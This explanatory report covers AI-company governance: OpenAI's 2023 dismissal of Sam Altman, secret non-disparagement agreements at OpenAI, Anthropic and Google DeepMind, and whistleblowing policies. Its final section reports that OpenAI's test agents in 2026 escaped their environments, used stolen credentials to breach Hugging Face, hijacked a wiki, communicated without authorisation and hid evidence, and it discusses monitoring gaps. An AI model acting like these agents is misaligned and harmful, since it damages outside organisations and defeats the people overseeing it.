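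Investors could have found the answer to their question immediately on Nate's dashboard, if its figures were accurate. They could also have checked Saniger's claim without the dashboard by asking for the total number of orders and the call center's payroll. If 300 contractors each completed 50 orders a day, they would have completed 15,000 in total. If the AI handled 99 percent of purchases, those 15,000 would be the remaining 1 percent, and Nate would have been processing 1.5 million orders a day. An investor could have compared that figure with Nate's sales without seeing any of its code.

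## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. He returned to the job four days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board.

Several former colleagues have made the allegations against Altman under oath. He denies being dishonest, and no court has found that he hid wrongdoing from the board.

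### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that these directors held no equity in the company.

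Six people sat on the board until that day. The three who worked at OpenAI were Altman; Greg Brockman, his co-founder and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

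In principle, directors with nothing to gain from a product could stop its release if it threatened the mission. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. But it relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. The independent directors were not in the building to see things for themselves. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met, and believed Toner lived at least part of the time in Washington, D.C. The directors could ask Altman for any document, but only if they knew there was something to ask about.

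Every part-time board has to judge its chief executive partly on information the executive supplies. Directors of an ordinary company can at least look at audited accounts, but OpenAI's directors had to judge whether the company was handling a new technology responsibly, which no auditor measured.

### The board's complaints and the replies

The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

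In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show, a podcast, that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest when he took the stand on 12 May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026). When Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW.

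Toner's best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. In a deposition played at the trial, she said she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's.

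Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, replied to the podcast that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Slashdot. He added that an independent review had found the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety. Neither point addresses whether the directors knew about the launch. Boards don't usually approve individual products, and nobody can keep a public chatbot secret for long, so the failure to tell the directors may have been careless rather than deceptive. Still, this board existed to judge how OpenAI's technology would affect the public, which it could not do for a launch it did not know about.

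Toner also said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He did own the fund. OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, but Altman raised its money from outside investors and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). A filing of 29 March 2024 showed that he no longer owned or controlled it. Quartz reports that OpenAI called the original structure "a temporary arrangement" that involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

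The fund launched in 2021, so the temporary arrangement lasted about three years. Toner's complaint could be fair even if OpenAI's reply is accurate, since someone can control a fund without taking a share of its profits. The board was responsible for deciding whether this created a conflict of interest, but if Toner is right, it did not know about the arrangement.

The complaints about safety are more serious and harder to establish. Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes multiple times. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review.

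If Murati is right, Altman made a false statement to an executive who worked for him, which is different from lying to the board. The directors still had reason to care, because they relied on executives like her to ensure that safety reviews took place. OpenAI again responded in general terms, citing the finding from the review of the dismissal that product safety had not motivated it. That finding doesn't contradict Toner, since a director can object to false information about a safety process without believing that the product is dangerous.

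Toner's last complaint is about how Altman responded to an article she published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. She says Altman then tried to push her off the board by "lying to other board members", according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Sutskever testified that he had thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate", had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it. Altman could therefore have had an ordinary reason to want her gone, but that doesn't show what he told the other directors.

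### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before November 2023 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons.

In autumn 2023, Sutskever discussed his concerns about Altman with the three independent directors, and one or more of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

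Much of the memo concerned how Altman managed people. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and later led Anthropic. In a section on GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety review. Some of this could count as deceit, though some of it could also describe a manager who avoids confrontation by telling each person what they want to hear.

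When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little of the memo. He said it "didn't occur to me" to talk to the people named in it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One claim, about why Altman had left an earlier job, came from another executive, who told Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He did not speak to Kwon either, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

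The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether they had. He said he had not learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". If Altman was as manipulative as the memo claimed, the secrecy was prudent. But it also prevented anyone who disagreed with the memo from correcting it before the board acted.

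### Four days without a chief executive

The directors told almost nobody in advance. They removed Brockman as chair in the same announcement, and he quit the company. They made Murati interim chief executive.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board's resignation and Altman's return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

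That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives then warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission, and closing the company could sometimes serve it. But Toner was telling the executives that their company was expendable without explaining what Altman had done to put it at risk.

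Sutskever signed the letter supporting Altman and testified that he did so to try to save the company. Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive and that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She still wanted him to remain chief executive because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

### The WilmerHale review

D'Angelo stayed on the board that took over when Altman returned, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Taylor joined him. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to an update OpenAI (2023) posted on 8 December.

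The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, and found that the directors had acted quickly, "without a full inquiry", and had given Altman no opportunity to respond. They concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

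WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This could mean that Altman had not been candid, or only that the directors honestly reported their belief that he had not been. The full report might make clear which, but OpenAI did not publish it, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The summary covers the old board's motives and procedure but does not mention ChatGPT's launch, the startup fund or GPT-4 Turbo.

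OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the report. Witnesses speak more freely in confidence, and a company that publishes a law firm's findings can lose its legal privilege. But OpenAI chose which findings to release and has since used them to answer Toner. Outsiders can't check those findings against the rest of the report. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

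The new board declared its full confidence in Altman, who rejoined it as a director. It also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline might give future directors information that hasn't passed through the chief executive, if employees trust it and its reports reach the board.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk provided $38 million of OpenAI's early funding and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit's mission and enriched insiders. By then Musk had founded a competitor, xAI. Altman's candour was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack his credibility and to argue that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business.

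Witnesses at the trial gave sworn testimony supporting some earlier press reports and podcast remarks. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and cited no single cause. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Sutskever confirmed the memo's central accusation to the jury. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. In his deposition, he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for that long.

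Several witnesses had something to gain. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so his testimony against its chief executive went somewhat against his own interest. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Schizer had received at least $300,000 for his work, and in forming his opinion he assumed that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true.

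On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled the board. Even a verdict for Musk might have left the second question open, because his claim concerned the use of a charity's assets. One of Musk's lawyers promised an appeal.

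### How far the comparison with Theranos holds

The directors of Theranos and OpenAI both depended on their chief executives for most of what they knew. George Shultz, a Theranos director, heard his grandson's warning over dinner and did nothing, while OpenAI's independent directors listened to Sutskever, asked him for evidence and dismissed Altman.

The alleged concealment at OpenAI also differed from that at Theranos. Theranos's laboratory had quality-control records that showed its device failing, and patients received wrong results. Nobody at the trial produced anything comparable from OpenAI, and ChatGPT worked well enough for the public to judge it directly. The directors complained that they learned important things late, or in a misleading form, from someone they had to rely on. That can prevent a board from doing its job even if nothing illegal happened, but it is much weaker evidence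 of wrongdoing than Theranos's laboratory records.

Elizabeth Holmes held more than 99 percent of the votes at Theranos, so she could not lose one. Altman had no such protection, and four directors removed him in a day. He returned because employees threatened the company's future by siding with him, and Microsoft offered him a job. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, which the Theranos board lacked, but it could not make the dismissal last when the staff and the largest investor would follow him.

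Some employees were presumably motivated by money as well as loyalty, since their equity would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about his own equity.

### Whether the board's silence weakened it

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but would not explain what it meant. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although she had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Employees who knew less than she did had only the board's one-sentence accusation. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Whether or not Altman and Brockman made those calls, the board gave staff no detailed account of its own to counter that claim.

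The directors had some reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as their source just as she took over as interim chief executive. Accusing Altman of specific lies could have led to a lawsuit, and the board had not verified the details. If it had published the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, reporters would soon have asked whether the model had skipped its safety review, and Sutskever, at least, could not have answered.

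A fuller statement might not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both ended up wanting Altman back because they feared the company would fall apart without him. Other employees could easily have read the whole memo and reached the same conclusion.

The weeks before the dismissal probably mattered more. The directors could have hired a law firm then to interview Kwon and the others named in the memo, as WilmerHale did for their successors a month too late. Altman might have found out and moved against the directors first, as Sutskever feared. But the board would have had firsthand accounts to show Murati, Microsoft and the staff, and the interviews would have exposed any mistakes in the memo before the board dismissed anyone over it.

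## Agreements that stop AI company staff from criticising their employers

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and would not explain why, many of the company's former employees had probably signed an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also required them to keep it secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024.

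The non-disparagement agreement applied to the people best placed to notice a crime, though nobody has shown that it concealed one. AI companies have since had to explain similar terms in their own contracts.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work roughly like shares. When someone with vested units left, OpenAI sent them a letter saying they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep the units. This condition came from the contracts that granted employees the units. A person who signs a release of claims usually gives up the right to sue a former employer, so few people would have worried about the condition when they joined.

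OpenAI's release went much further. Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that it forbade people from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, reproduces some of the clauses, including one that made the employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. Because OpenAI was worth billions, those damages could be far more than the employee owned.

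Another clause forbade former employees to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. Scholl at first interpreted this as prohibiting anything that might harm the business, which could include supporting a new regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only stopped people from stealing business relationships, and Scholl now notes in the post that Hilton may be right. Even if he is, a former employee still could not publicly call the company reckless.

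The confidentiality agreements that employees signed when they joined OpenAI still applied after they left, so the company did not need the exit agreement to protect its trade secrets. The exit agreement mainly added a ban on criticism based on facts that were already public.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. By refusing, he stood to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers.

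News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Losing it would have left his family with about $300,000 at the lower estimate and about $350,000 at the higher one.

He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". His earlier confidentiality agreement still prevented him from revealing what he had learned there, so he was risking most of his savings for the right to comment on public information.

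Because Kokotajlo had not signed, the secrecy clause did not apply to him either. He described his choice in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, and Piper cited it in her article six days later. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication. The next day Altman announced that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept his, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

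### What executives said they knew

Altman apologised, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", according to a leaked message that Vox reported and Hasnain quotes. That would have been around the time Kokotajlo left. Kwon took the blame for how long the provision had gone unnoticed.

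Five days after her first article, Piper published company documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles employees' equity, and that several passages gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating the 60-day condition.

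A chief executive signs many long documents that lawyers have drafted, so Altman may never have read those passages. Kwon's explanation is weaker, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. The signatures show that both men approved the documents, but not that either understood at the time how OpenAI was using them.

OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. If the memo is accurate, OpenAI had never carried out its threat, though people who signed because of it had still kept quiet.

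### The people who may have signed

Scholl estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, working from an incomplete list of former staff and assuming that most had given in to the financial pressure. When Scholl's post appeared, only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them.

The number was low partly because the secrecy clause could outlast the ban on criticism. A former employee commented that OpenAI's email released them from the non-disparagement agreement but apparently not from the duty to hide its existence, so they had to write back for permission to mention it. OpenAI worded its emails to other people differently, and in some it said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement.

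The post's list included people who had gone on to work at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Several names later came off the list after those people said they had never signed. The concern was that someone might have to judge OpenAI's models or advise on regulating the company while under a secret promise not to criticise it.

A commenter replied that evaluators and officials already avoid attacking companies because they want to look impartial, and that they probably felt free to say what their jobs required. This is plausible for routine work, but an evaluator who found something alarming would have had a private reason to soften the finding, and readers of the evaluation would not have known about that reason.

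Beth Barnes, who leads METR, another outside evaluator, had signed such an agreement. She wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before. She thought the agreement probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word and to trust her with confidential information.

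In her view, other pressures did more to discourage criticism. Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person saw inside a company. A company can also retaliate informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate or by making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Both pressures remain when a company drops its non-disparagement clauses.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

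They asked companies developing advanced AI to commit to four things:

1. to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism;
2. to create anonymous ways of reporting concerns;
3. to support a culture of open criticism;
4. not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first request two weeks earlier. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because one document can describe both a danger to the public and a method competitors would like to copy. An employee who publishes it may be right about the danger and still harm the company's business.

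OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and a new safety committee. Both let staff raise concerns inside the company, but the signatories also wanted to be able to warn the public. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who signed, told CNN that outsiders could not easily tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

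Kokotajlo also gave interviews. He accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A former employee who had signed the exit agreement could have lost their equity for making the same remark.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees wrote to Gary Gensler, the SEC chair. According to Nicodemus in the trade publication Compliance Week, they alleged that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements "prohibited and discouraged" staff from reporting securities law violations to federal regulators. They also alleged that the agreements required employees to give up any right to a whistleblower reward and to notify the company if they communicated with regulators.

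These allegations are more serious than a ban on public criticism. If the employees' letter is accurate, an employee who suspected executives of misleading investors and contacted the SEC would have had to tell the company, and so would have exposed themselves to the people they were reporting. At Theranos, by contrast, Holmes and Balwani had to guess who was talking. An SEC rule restricts agreements that hinder reports to the agency.

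Five US senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise people for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August with questions, including how many employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

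### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, LessWrong users asked whether Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, used similar agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

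A severance agreement usually offers extra money to someone the company is laying off or dismissing. An employee who turned down Anthropic's offer would have lost that payment but kept any savings they had already earned.

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. A researcher who left in 2022 replied that their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to reveal it. Anthropic later released the researcher from the whole agreement. McCandlish may not have known what every contract contained, but Anthropic had used at least one secret non-disparagement agreement, and it had said nothing publicly about its own terms in May, when OpenAI was apologising for similar ones.

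### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the company had signed a deal in April that let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work. She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.

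Google has said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Liguori objected on moral and political grounds to contracts that journalists had covered for years, so she was not revealing a secret fraud.

A Google whistleblower's employment contract banned her from criticising the company for life. She spoke to reporters anyway. She said she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

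Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found the same clause. The Washington Post reported their protest on 3 November, after reviewing a contract and interviewing two employees. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). They feared it could stop researchers from warning the public about the risks of AI. "The public wants to know and deserves to know," one of them told the Post, as quoted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

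A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google's new contracts also no longer extended the ban beyond employment, but existing contracts had not changed.

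Staff wanted Google to change the old contracts too. A later executive could reverse a statement about enforcement more easily than an amended contract. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December Google was considering amending them. The London office was also about to vote on forming a union for its 1,200 employees. Liguori told Steinhorn that her research had found no other frontier AI company with such a restrictive clause. That may be true now, but until 2024 OpenAI also had a lifetime ban, which was secret.

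| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving | Mostly in severance agreements | On joining |
| What refusing could cost | Vested equity | Severance pay | The job |
| Ban on revealing the agreement | Yes | In at least one case | None reported |
| What the company changed | Dropped the standard clause in 2024 and promised to release most former staff | Began removing the terms in June 2024 | Ended the lifetime ban for new hires and was considering changes to old contracts in December 2026 |

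### The companies' case for such clauses

A dismissed employee may know only part of the reason, and the company may be unable to explain its side publicly without revealing private information about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. The company therefore offers a few weeks' or months' pay in exchange for a promise not to criticise it. Lawyers' standard templates often include this clause, along with one that keeps the terms confidential so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same payment. An employee who wants to stay free to criticise the company can refuse the money.

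Agreements not to criticise an employer work best when the company pays something new for silence about a private dispute. OpenAI instead sought silence by using equity that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports. Google DeepMind asked for silence when it hired people, before there was any dispute to settle. A lifetime ban on criticism also covers a company's effect on the public as well as its disputes with former staff.

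The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry about an employee who publishes a model's design, but a much weaker reason to ban criticism in general, because an ordinary nondisclosure agreement already protects the design.

### Why a clause can work even if no court would enforce it

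Barnes later received legal advice that her agreement with OpenAI was unlikely to be enforceable. A Google DeepMind employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google has not said that this was the purpose of its clause, which may have survived from an old template, but the clause can intimidate staff either way.

Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the company would cancel it over a critical blog post. The expected loss from publishing is $100,000, before any legal fees. Even at 1 percent, it is $20,000. The author earns nothing from the post, and any benefit goes mostly to other people. Many sensible people would stay quiet, even if they thought the company would almost certainly never try to cancel the equity or would lose in court if it did.

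Legal fees alone, like those the Shultz family paid in the Theranos case, can be enough to deter staff from speaking out. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after someone leaves a job, but a researcher who wants to criticise a military contract can't easily know in advance whether the law would protect them.

Staff who keep quiet also never give a judge the chance to strike out the clause. If its terms are secret, they can't discuss it with each other or find out that someone else ignored it without being sued. Liguori said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". After she spoke, Google told her colleagues that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left.

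### Whistleblowing policies in 2026

An employee who wants to report a problem also needs to know whom to tell and whether that person answers to the executives involved. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy explains how staff can report problems, prohibits retaliation and states that staff may go to government agencies such as the SEC.

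AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections, sees several gaps in OpenAI's policy. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding. The policy does not clearly separate the people who handle complaints from the legal department, human resources or executives. It also doesn't rule out OpenAI using legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of a later lawsuit.

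By January 2026, Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it, but AIWI still counted OpenAI as the only major AI company to have published its policy in full. Anthropic had stated more explicitly that neither nondisclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent staff from reporting safety concerns.

In 2024, an Anthropic employee described one of the company's reporting channels. Current and former staff could anonymously report a breach of its safety policy through an outside platform. Reports went first to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the policy, or to the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When a reader asked about complaints against the chief executive, the employee agreed that staff should have another director to go to, and offered to suggest it. Anthropic may have changed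 the arrangement since.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compares companies on these points in its AI Safety Index. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for its statement about the agreements. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. At the time, Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain still contained the lifetime ban, and many people who had signed them did not notice it until Liguori resigned nine months later.

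## OpenAI's undisclosed agent incidents and the firing of three researchers in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. (An agent is an AI system that can work on a task by itself for a long time.) OpenAI has admitted this, but outsiders revealed some of the incidents first. Around 1 October it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the most serious incident.

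OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they acted within the scope of their jobs and that the accusation was a pretext. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals or found that OpenAI broke the law by disclosing incidents late.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide the evidence, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

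*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), says that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had "slipped out of control" only after Hugging Face announced the breach. This order does not prove that OpenAI was hiding the breach, since a company that isn't watching its agents closely may learn of a break-in from the victim. But the commentary also says that OpenAI had already caught the agents breaking confinement to collude, and still failed to monitor their reasoning.

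Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman in October, citing The New York Times. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Even if this allegation is true, the executives knew about a weakness in their monitoring, not about a break-in. Elizabeth Holmes, by contrast, knew that her device was failing while Theranos was using it on patients.

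In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring was possible. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have caught the agents in July, because engineers can more easily build a monitor for an attack they have already seen.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days to examine internal records about the breach. Their detailed report, published in late August, showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief", and critics faulted OpenAI for allowing too little time and access. Still, OpenAI was more open than Theranos and Uber, which had hidden the main facts from the regulators investigating them.

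### The German wiki and later disclosures

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses at both companies. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later Casar said neither company had been transparent enough (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

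That same week, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that independent researchers revealed the hijacking and that OpenAI had reportedly known about it for months. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI kept at least one incident, apparently the wiki hijacking, quiet "for weeks" until outside investigators found it. By either estimate, OpenAI already knew about the hijacking when it answered Casar. Koch and his co-authors also quote a complaint that the company was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents.

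Like Uber's security team, OpenAI's engineers would have had good reason to keep quiet until they had closed the security gap, and they also needed to work out what the agents had done. These reasons could easily explain a delay of several days, or perhaps a few weeks if they had to search many records. A delay of months would be much harder to explain, especially after Congress had asked about security lapses.

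Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Altman on 9 September, after new press reports on how the agents had carried out a major breach and concealed their actions, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). Later that month, news organisations reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and several US government websites. OpenAI said its agents had probed the federal sites without its knowledge. If so, it could not have disclosed those incidents when they happened, and poor monitoring explains the delay better than secrecy does.

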